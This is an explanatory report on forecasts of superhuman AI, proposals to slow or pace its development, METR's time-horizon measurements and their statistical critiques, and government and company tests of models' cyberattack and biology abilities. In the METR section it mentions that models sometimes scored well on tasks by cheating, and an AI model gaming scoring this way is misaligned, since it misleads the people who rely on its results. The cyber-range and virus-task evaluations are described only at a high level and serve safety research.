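# Forecasting superhuman AI within two years, and whether governments could coordinate a slowdown

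## What is being forecast and what a slowdown would slow

Forecasts of superhuman AI estimate when AI systems will outperform the best human experts, first at AI research itself and then at most other intellectual work. Slowdown proposals call for companies or governments to deliberately limit how fast AI approaches that point. Both concern frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, including unreleased ones. Some forecasters now think superhuman AI is very near. The AI Futures Project is a small group that publishes forecasts and scenarios. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027.

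How useful a slowdown would be depends on how much warning forecasters can give, because a slowdown takes time to arrange. Governments have to agree on what to limit, companies have to let inspectors in, and rival states need a way to check on one another. Diplomats could negotiate a treaty at the usual speed if they had fifteen years, but with only eighteen months, the only measures that would matter are those that could start almost immediately.

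Any date for superhuman AI also depends on a guess about whether people will slow its development. Lifland and colleagues gave their dates "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", so a successful slowdown would not prove them wrong. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe how forecasts can themselves change the pace of development. Forecasts of early arrival attract money and talent, which may speed development up, but they can also alarm regulators, which may slow it down. Sarma and colleagues cite the precedent of Moore's law, an observation about the pace of progress in computer chips that the chip industry adopted as a timetable. They recommend that forecasters answer conditional questions, such as how far a date would move under a given policy.

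### The milestones

"Superhuman" is too vague to forecast a date for, because AI already beats people at some tasks and fails at others. The AI Futures Project instead uses a series of milestones. The first relevant one is the Automated Coder (AC), an AI so good that a leading company would sooner dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses a stricter definition for calculations, in which an AC running on 5% of the company's computing power would get the coding done as fast as the human coders would without AI.

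Coding is only part of AI research. Researchers also have to choose which experiments to run and interpret the results, a skill the group calls research taste. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) has both skills, and a company would choose it over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is a higher level, better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. The group's working test for TED-AI is whether the system, with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States.

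The definitions of the milestones have changed. In AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario that the group published in April 2025, an SAR had to do the best researcher's job faster, and cheaply enough for a company to run many copies. The later definition requires only that an SAR match the best researchers. SAR forecasts made in early 2025 and late 2026 are therefore for somewhat different milestones.

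Two forecasters can also seem to disagree when they are dating different milestones. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), in January 2026 Eli Lifland expected AC about a year and a half later than the group's model forecast, and TED-AI about a year and a half earlier. Lifland thought the model left out some obstacles to automating coding, and also some things that would speed up progress afterwards, such as AI designing and manufacturing better chips. Whether Lifland's forecast for "superhuman AI" was earlier or later than the model's therefore depends on which milestone the term refers to.

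People also confuse a capability with its effects. Sarma and colleagues separate the first existence of a capable system, probably inside the company that built it, from its wide use and from measurable changes in the economy. A computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. American factories took two to four decades to turn electricity into productivity gains across whole sectors, though software spreads much faster than wiring. For anyone planning a slowdown, the date when a capable system first exists seems the important one, since the system can be dangerous before its maker sells it.

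### Capability thresholds

Company safety policies can require action before AI reaches TED-AI. They rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, set in advance, at which a company or government says stronger safeguards or a halt are due. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have such policies. The thresholds come this early because, as Sarma and colleagues explain, a system well short of general intelligence may still be dangerous in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic's policy also includes a threshold for AI that carries out AI research on its own.

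A single convincing demonstration can show that a model has passed a threshold. If the threshold is breaking into a certain kind of computer network unaided, one success under fair conditions is enough.

Ruling out a capability is much harder than demonstrating it. A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability, or because the testers gave it poor tools, too little time or the wrong instructions. It may also fail by chance. Even a model that succeeds in 14% of its attempts at an attack would fail twenty independent attempts in a row about one time in twenty, and an attacker who could use it to try a hundred times would almost certainly get in.

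Predicting when a model will pass a threshold requires a trend and the point on that trend where the threshold lies. Forecasts often lack the second. Many forecasts of AC extrapolate the length of coding task that AI can complete, but Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear what length corresponds to AC, or whether any finite length does. A forecast that gets the trend right could therefore still be wrong about the date by years.

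### What drives progress

AI progress has four main inputs. Computation, or "compute", is the work chips do to train a model and to run the many smaller experiments that come before. Algorithms are the methods that turn computation into ability. Data is what the model learns from. Labour is the work of writing code and choosing experiments, done by people and increasingly by AI systems.

Forecasters often combine the first two into effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. The *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, from the AI trends research group Epoch AI, measures computation in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. In these units, effective compute is the number of operations a developer would need to reach the same performance if algorithms had not improved.

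Lifland's best guess in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* is that training computation grows about 4.5-fold a year and that better algorithms make each operation about 6.3 times as effective each year. Together these raise effective compute about 28-fold a year. The algorithmic estimate is uncertain because measured efficiency gains were usually 2.5 to 3.5 times a year on tests of language and general knowledge, and more than ten times a year in mathematics and coding. Over two years, a threefold annual gain in algorithms would raise effective compute about 180-fold and a tenfold gain about 2,000-fold, a range that would remain even if forecasters knew exactly how many chips would be running in 2028.

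Better algorithms also weaken laws that use training computation as a threshold. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose systems trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, as *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) explains. Regulators can count operations more easily than they can measure abilities. But if algorithms improve 6.3-fold a year, then two years after the threshold is set, a developer needs only a fortieth of the computation, about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, to match a system that was originally at the threshold.

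### How progress could feed on itself

Recursive self-improvement means AI doing the research that produces more capable AI, which then does that research better. In the AI Futures Project's model, the process begins with coding. As AI takes over the programming, a company can set up experiments faster, but it has a limited number of chips to run them on, so further gains in coding help less and less. Research taste, the ability to choose good experiments, then becomes the main source of acceleration because better experiments yield more progress from the same chips. Once AI has better taste than any human researcher, it can improve the taste of its own successors.

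Two opposing tendencies determine whether this speeds up or fades out. Ideas get harder to find, so each further improvement takes more research effort, but better taste makes each experiment yield more. The group expresses the balance as a number, *b*, which is defined in terms of uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up research. The value of *b* is the time one doubling of uplift takes, divided by the time the previous doubling took.

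Suppose the first doubling takes twelve months. If *b* is 0.7, the next three take about 8.4, 5.9 and 4.1 months, so uplift grows sixteenfold in about two and a half years. If *b* is 1.2, the same four doublings take more than five years.

In December 2025 the group's central estimate for *b* was about 1.2, counting only improvements in taste, and 38% of its simulations had *b* below 1. Growing chip supplies would make the real process faster than these figures imply. The figures deserve only modest trust because the group describes many of its inputs as intuitive guesses and has since found that the model underestimated how much AI was already speeding up research.

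Chips and data could both hold the process back. New chip designs take a long time to manufacture in quantity, whereas a better algorithm can go into the next training run. In the model, data improves in step with algorithms, and Lifland moved a personal forecast later partly because that might be too optimistic.

*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* raises a more general objection, based on a rule in computer engineering that the part of a job nobody can speed up limits the speed of the whole. If AI did nine tenths of the research instantly and the remaining tenth took as long as before, research would go only ten times faster. The usual reply is that companies would work around the slow part. For example, they could use almost unlimited AI labour to favour research that needs a lot of labour and few chips. Nobody has yet seen a fully automated laboratory, so the argument depends on guesses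 about which steps would stay slow.

How much warning outsiders get also depends on where the acceleration happens. Sarma and colleagues note that it could happen inside AI companies before they release anything, and that those companies hold the best evidence about it, such as records of who or what wrote the code. Outsiders might therefore learn of it late.

### Slowdown, pause and ban

A slowdown limits how fast AI capabilities advance without stopping development. Its supporters mostly call it pacing, which *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines as moderating when AI above a given capability level gets built in a given jurisdiction. A pause is a temporary halt to training or research that would advance the frontier. A ban forbids some class of system or activity and sets no date for resuming. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier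 AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to make pacing possible.

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) prefers pacing to a pause, arguing that halting and then resuming in a worse position looks like a blunder, but concedes that no one yet knows what pacing means in practice. Its effects would depend largely on which input it restricts.

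A slowdown could limit the computation that companies use for research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) imagine a company that uses 64% of its computation to make models more capable and 19% to serve customers. Under their scheme, the research share might fall to 19% and the customers' share rise to 51%, which would keep the company's chips busy. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, their term for runaway self-improvement, by a year. They do not think a year would be enough, and would use it to set up something more durable.

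A slowdown could instead restrict AI labour, for instance by making companies wait before using a new model in their own research. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that inspectors would still have to track computation, because a company could run the forbidden work on unmonitored machines.

Algorithms could still improve during a pause that covered only large training runs. By Lifland's figures, if researchers kept experimenting at the usual rate, potential effective compute would grow about 6.3-fold in a year with no growth in training computation, compared with 28-fold without the pause. Companies could use the improved algorithms as soon as the pause ended. To stop progress altogether, a pause would also have to cover experiments.

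A ban on training that did not also limit research would get harder to enforce the longer it lasted. Each improvement in algorithms lowers the number of chips a violator would need, and smaller clusters of chips are easier to hide.

### Medians and distributions

Forecasters usually summarise their views with a median, the date by which they think an event has an even chance of happening. The median is one point on a probability distribution, which shows how likely the forecaster thinks each possible date is. In December 2025, Lifland's median for AC was mid-2032, with a 10% chance of arrival by mid-2027 and a 10% chance of arrival after 2085. The distribution stretches much further on the late side, partly because the AI Futures Project expects growth in chips and staff to slow in later years, which could long delay a milestone that isn't reached early.

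Readers who confuse one summary statistic of a forecast with another can think the forecasters changed their minds when they didn't. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) built the scenario in *AI 2027* around the mode, the single year they thought most likely, but their medians were later. Newspapers then compared that year with a different kind of number from a newer model, and the AI Futures Project says the comparison was wrong.

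Even a correctly reported median can leave out what a government most needs to know. The two invented forecasts below both have a median at the end of 2032.

| Chance that the milestone has arrived | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---:|---:|
| By the end of 2028 | 5% | 30% |
| By the end of 2032 | 50% | 50% |
| By the end of 2045 | 95% | 65% |

A journalist would put the same date in a headline about either forecast. But if a government needed until the end of 2028 to put a slowdown in place, forecaster A would put the chance of it coming too late at one in twenty, and forecaster B at nearly one in three.

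## METR's time horizons and what they predict for two years ahead

Forecasting the next two years requires a measure of AI ability that can be tracked from one model to the next. The best known is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, introduced it in March 2025. The AI Futures Project has called the test behind it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

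### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with tasks of known length. Most are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and each comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result. To time a task, METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, asks them to work as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. If one person took an hour and another took four, the task would count as two hours long. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR could not get usable timings for 29% of its tasks and used an expert's figure instead.

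An AI model then attempts the same tasks, usually six times each, with software that lets it use tools and work in steps. Staff look for runs in which the model got a good score by cheating, and rescore them. The horizon doesn't depend on how long the model takes, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean that a model can work alone for eight hours. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

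METR next fits a curve for each model. If *p* is the model's chance of success and *t* is the human time, the original version of the curve is:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

The fraction on the left is the odds of success. A higher α means a more able model, and β sets how quickly its odds fall as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses the logarithm of *t*, doubling a task's length lowers the odds by the same proportion whether it goes from one hour to two or from ten hours to twenty. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the odds are even, and the 80% horizon is the length at which they are four to one.

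Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and its odds of success halve whenever the task length doubles. Its odds are two to one on eight-hour tasks and four to one on four-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is four hours. On the same curve, its 99% horizon would be under ten minutes. METR does not report 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

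A model's chance of success varies among tasks at its 50% horizon. METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 succeeded every time on a third of the tasks of roughly that length, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR plots the horizons of record-setting models on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fits a straight line. A straight line on that scale means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time.

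### How fast the horizon has grown

The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) raised the possibility that the doubling time had shortened to four months in 2024.

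In January 2026 METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and increased the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports the doubling times below. The last column shows how much the horizon would grow in two years at each of the new rates.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth in two years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
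| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 13-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 48-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 300-fold |

METR rounds 196 days to seven months, though it is closer to six and a half. The recent rates are faster on both sets of tasks, but part of the measured speed comes from METR's choice of tasks. On the new set, the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper even though the models were the same. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

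In early 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. It argued that companies had been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results, and could not keep doing so once it took up a large share of their computing budgets. The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a doubling time of about 3.6 months from METR's latest update, which is still tenfold growth a year.

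The horizon of any one recent model is much less certain than the trend. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In March, it tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and estimated at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on these tasks.

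The intervals are wide because METR can only locate the 50% point with tasks that a model sometimes fails, and few of those are left. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, counts 19 software tasks in METR's set that METR expects would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the enlarged set "nearly saturated". The human times for long tasks are also poorly supported, since METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

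Replacing these tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars, not counting the cost of designing them.

On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Faisal reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week (40 hours). A rise from 16 hours in March to 40 by November would be only 1.3 doublings in up to eight months, which may be slower than one every 3.6 months. But METR used different tasks for the two figures, and 40 hours is well inside the interval for Mythos Preview, so the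 comparison is weak evidence of a slowdown.

### Extending the line

A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 125 times the 16-hour horizon METR gave for Mythos Preview, so reaching a one-year horizon would take about seven doublings. At 105 days per doubling, a rate between METR's figures for models since 2023 and since 2024, that would take about two years, until spring 2028. At seven months per doubling, it would take about four years.

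The next table repeats the calculation from both ends of the Mythos Preview interval, and from a 40-hour horizon in November 2026.

| Starting point | Doublings to 2,000 hours | At 105 days each | At seven months each |
|---|---:|---|---|
| 8.5 hours, March 2026 | 7.9 | Mid-2028 | Late 2030 |
| 16 hours, March 2026 | 7.0 | Spring 2028 | Spring 2030 |
| 55 hours, March 2026 | 5.2 | Autumn 2027 | Spring 2029 |
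| 40 hours, November 2026 | 5.6 | Mid-2028 | Early 2030 |

The forecast date depends more on the doubling time than on the starting point, and the newer measurement hardly changes it. At the faster rate, going from one end of Mythos Preview's interval to the other changes the date by about nine months, while switching to the slower rate moves the central date by two years.

Two years of growth from 16 hours would bring the time horizon to about 170 hours (one working month) at the slower rate and about 2,000 hours at the faster one. Including the uncertainty in the starting point widens the range to between about 90 hours (just over two working weeks) and about 6,800 hours (more than three working years).

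Even that range assumes that growth stays exponential. METR defends the assumption by noting that an exponential fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. METR has also seen no sign of growth levelling off. But the early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential, as METR also points out, so a good fit so far can't rule out a later slowdown.

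Cotra, who works at METR, has published one of the few forecasts of the time horizon that can already be compared with results. In January 2026, when the record was about five hours, the long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra's median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 came within weeks, and in March Cotra called the forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it. The November figure of about a working week is at the top of the January range and well below the March guess. The comparison is loose because the tasks differ, but Cotra's forecast for less than a year ahead was apparently too low in January and may have been too high in March.

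### The statistical reanalysis of October 2026

Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, reanalysed METR's public data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They mainly asked whether each doubling of the time a task takes people adds the same amount of difficulty for AI, as METR's formula assumes.

Nguyen and Fithian compared four ways of fitting the data. METR's original method gives each AI model its own α and β. METR had also tried a version with a single β for all AI models, and Nguyen and Fithian used this as their baseline because it predicted results better on 11 of their 12 measures. They also built two alternatives. Model 1 replaces log₂ *t* in the formula with a spline, a flexible curve that all the AI models share. The curve can rise at different rates in different places but never falls.

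Model 2 uses item-response theory, a statistical method used for standardised tests, to estimate the difficulty of every task and the ability of every AI model. Difficulty depends partly on how long a task takes humans, but a task or a whole family of related tasks can be harder or easier than expected for its length. Model 2 also accounts for the similarity between repeated runs on the same task. If runs were independent, an AI model would get the same result in every run on about 60% of tasks. The actual figure was 83%, so six runs on one task provide much less information than runs on six different tasks.

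To compare the methods, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results on each group after fitting each method to the other four. Both new methods scored better than the baseline on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and for most individual AI models the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

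The fitted curve is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task in METR's set is barely harder for AI than a two-minute one. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of their estimates for models in the flat region, mostly models from the GPT-4 era, fall outside METR's 95% intervals.

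METR's overall picture still mostly holds. The methods nearly agree about the strongest AI models, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, since none of the methods uses release dates. They also found that the ability scores from Model 2, once rescaled, match METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability on these tasks even where its conversion into hours is wrong.

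The reanalysis is more troubling for extrapolation. METR's tasks at the time went up to about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why longer ones should follow the same straight line. A small gain in ability would carry the horizon from 30 to 300 hours if difficulty barely rose over that range, but the horizon could stall while ability kept improving if difficulty rose steeply. Six of the seven doublings between 16 and 2,000 hours lie beyond 30 hours.

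METR treats the human task times as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, examined the effect of errors in those times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The horizons were less stable. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. An error that size would move the date in the worked example by about four months at the faster rate or eight at the slower one. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which would also affect the doubling time.

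Lewis (2026) makes a broader objection in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, arguing that benchmark scores can rank models but cannot measure how many times better one is than another, so they cannot show whether progress is speeding up. METR's method partly answers this because an hour of skilled work is a real unit with a known cost. But the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes is an example of the problem Lewis describes, because a large step in the score there corresponds to a small step in ability.

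### From task length to real work

METR's tasks are more self-contained than most jobs. They come with clear instructions and have results that a program can check, whereas employees rely on earlier conversations and knowledge of the project. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. It acknowledges that AI did worse on messier tasks, and that measured performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

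METR replies to several of these objections that the level of the horizon may be wrong for other kinds of work, but the growth rate is still informative. It found similar exponential trends in other fields, starting from different levels, and reports that the 80% horizon has grown at much the same rate as the 50% horizon. If the two grow at the same rate, requiring more reliability delays a milestone by a fixed period. In the earlier example, the 80% horizon was a quarter of the 50% horizon, so the delay is two doublings, or seven months at the faster rate.

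This reply works only where the time a task takes humans predicts how difficult it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR itself found little relation between the two in video understanding, and that another group found the same across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Software may also be a favourable case. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster recent progress on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. It cautions that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

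METR's November update included work that is harder to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models were asked to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of the evaluations useful. This bears directly on whether AI could soon take over AI research, because designing a good evaluation is itself part of that research. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI ran a similar test on its own work that month. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the organisation, and none met its standard for employees.

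Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure the gap between benchmark results and real work, using data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own research. Naam estimated the METR horizons of the companies' models from a capabilities index, then compared them with the length of real task the models completed 80% of the time. The estimated horizons were 33 times as long as the real tasks at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. Some of the gap could come from errors in estimating the horizons, because METR did not measure them directly. With a constant 33-fold gap, AI would reach a given horizon in real work about a year and a half after reaching it on the benchmark if horizons double every 105 days, and about three years after if they double every seven months. Naam also finds the gap widening, which would lengthen the delay and weaken METR's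 argument that the growth rate carries over to real work.

Cotra argues that automation could instead come sooner than the horizon suggests. A one-hour debugging job is hard to divide among several people, but a project that would take one person a year usually splits into pieces of a few weeks. If AI could consistently do 80-hour tasks, some systems might manage a large project while others carried out the parts. Cotra doubts this would fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months, but thinks it might work for a surprisingly large class of software projects.

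There is no agreed time horizon for full automation of coding, so the forecast date also depends on the target a forecaster picks. If the horizon doubles every 105 days, it would grow from 16 hours to a working month in about one year, a working year in two, and ten working years in three. If 80 hours were enough, a model with a 40-hour horizon would be one doubling away, though Cotra's argument requires consistent success and METR's headline figure is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time.

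## Testing models for dangerous cyber and biological abilities

Time horizons measure general skill at software work, but company safety policies depend on narrower questions, such as whether a model could break into a well-protected network or help an amateur make a virus. Testers can't answer these questions by letting a model attack a real target, so they use substitutes.

### How a dangerous-capability test works

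Testers begin with a threat scenario, which describes who might use the model to do harm and how much of the work the model would do. OpenAI bases its capability thresholds on such scenarios. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks if it can find unknown flaws in many hardened (strongly secured) real-world systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

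The testers then choose a proxy task, a safe one that needs similar skills. Early cyber tests mostly used short puzzles in which the model has to break into a small system and retrieve hidden text. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, decided that these puzzles were too simple and unrealistic (Ghanem, 2025, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*). It now also builds cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model must attack from start to finish.

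Biology proxies tend to be further from the harm. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an OpenAI test in which a model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support. The test uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics. A model that did well might help plan research, but making a weapon would take much more than that.

Testers also have to draw out the model's full ability. They switch off the safeguards that make it refuse, give it tools and let it work for a long time. AISI limits each attempt on its ranges to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). It found that the best models were still improving when they reached that limit.

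Finally, a rule connects the test result to a threshold. A company could wait until a model clearly demonstrates the ability, or it could act as soon as it can't rule the ability out. OpenAI took the second approach with Astra, the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Waiting for a clear demonstration would have delayed this response by 25 days, until 1 September, when OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the threshold, partly because it had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system.

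### The UK cyber ranges

One of AISI's ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

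The network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. The range follows many recommended security practices and, unlike the earlier ones, has no deliberately planted way in.

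AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reported that both OpenAI models had beaten the range in every completed run. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. The figures below come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
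| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in a row don't prove that GPT-6.2 Astra would always succeed, since a model that succeeded 78% of the time would have about a one in twenty chance of the same run. But even a 78% success rate would mean succeeding in most attempts. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

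The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what an ordinary customer could do with them. Zero Energy also had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's view that both models meet the Critical threshold. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. That fits the part of OpenAI's definition about new kinds of attack. It is less clear whether the targets were hard enough. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra separately and concluded in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that attackers could use the model to put real systems at meaningful risk, though Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

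Irregular also found almost no improvement in evasion, with GPT-6 Astra scoring 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%. Avoiding detection matters little on a network with no defenders, but it could matter a great deal on a real one. A range with people or software actively defending it might still stop these models.

Some sceptics doubted the earlier jump too. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports their argument that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and its launch caused no catastrophe. The lack of a catastrophe is weak evidence about ability, because OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with safeguards and AISI tests models without them.

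### Whether the trend predicted the jump

AISI estimates how fast cyber ability is growing using the time horizon at 80% success. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months by February 2026. Over two years, the horizon would grow eightfold at the first rate and about 34-fold at the second.

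Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. A separate estimate from Lyptus Research would not have predicted their performance much better. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus put the doubling time since 2024 at 5.7 months, longer than AISI's February figure.

AISI says its fitted curve is not a prediction and its evidence does not show when AI will reach any given threshold. The tasks it uses to measure the trend are self-contained, and the longest takes an expert 12 hours. Only six take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with a tight limit on tokens. AISI had no way to convert scores on these tasks into a model's chance of beating a hardened network. In spring 2026, a forecaster could have used the trend to predict rapid improvement, but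 not which model would be the first to beat a range like Zero Energy.

Success can arrive suddenly partly because small improvements in reliability compound over many steps. Suppose a model must complete 32 steps in sequence without a mistake. With a 90% chance of success at each step, it would complete the attack only about 3% of the time and would probably fail ten attempts in a row. At 99% per step it would succeed 72% of the time, and at 99.9% nearly always. These numbers are only an illustration, because real models can retry a failed step.

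Irregular's results fit this explanation. On its individual challenges, which test parts of an attack, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94% in simulated network attacks and 85% in finding and exploiting flaws, fairly close to GPT-6 Astra's 100% in both. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol always failed Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra always succeeded at it.

Counting completed steps can give more warning than recording only success or failure. For example, Opus 4.6 was getting halfway through The Last Ones before any model had finished it. But the later steps may be harder than the earlier ones, so a halfway score doesn't show when a model will finish.

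### The novice biology trial

Biology is harder to test because someone has to do the physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial, which ran in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet without AI.

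The participants worked alone on five tasks that modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

Hong and colleagues' main measure, chosen in advance, was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), which was not a statistically significant difference. The AI group did better at growing cells (69% to 55%), but that difference fell just short of significance. More of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

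A later analysis that combined all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval was 0.74 to 2.62, which ranges from a moderate reduction in the chance of success to more than a doubling.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. At the completion rates that occurred, it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Both figures were much too high, but the ratio between them, 2.25, is inside the trial's 95% interval for the main result (0.24 to 2.62).

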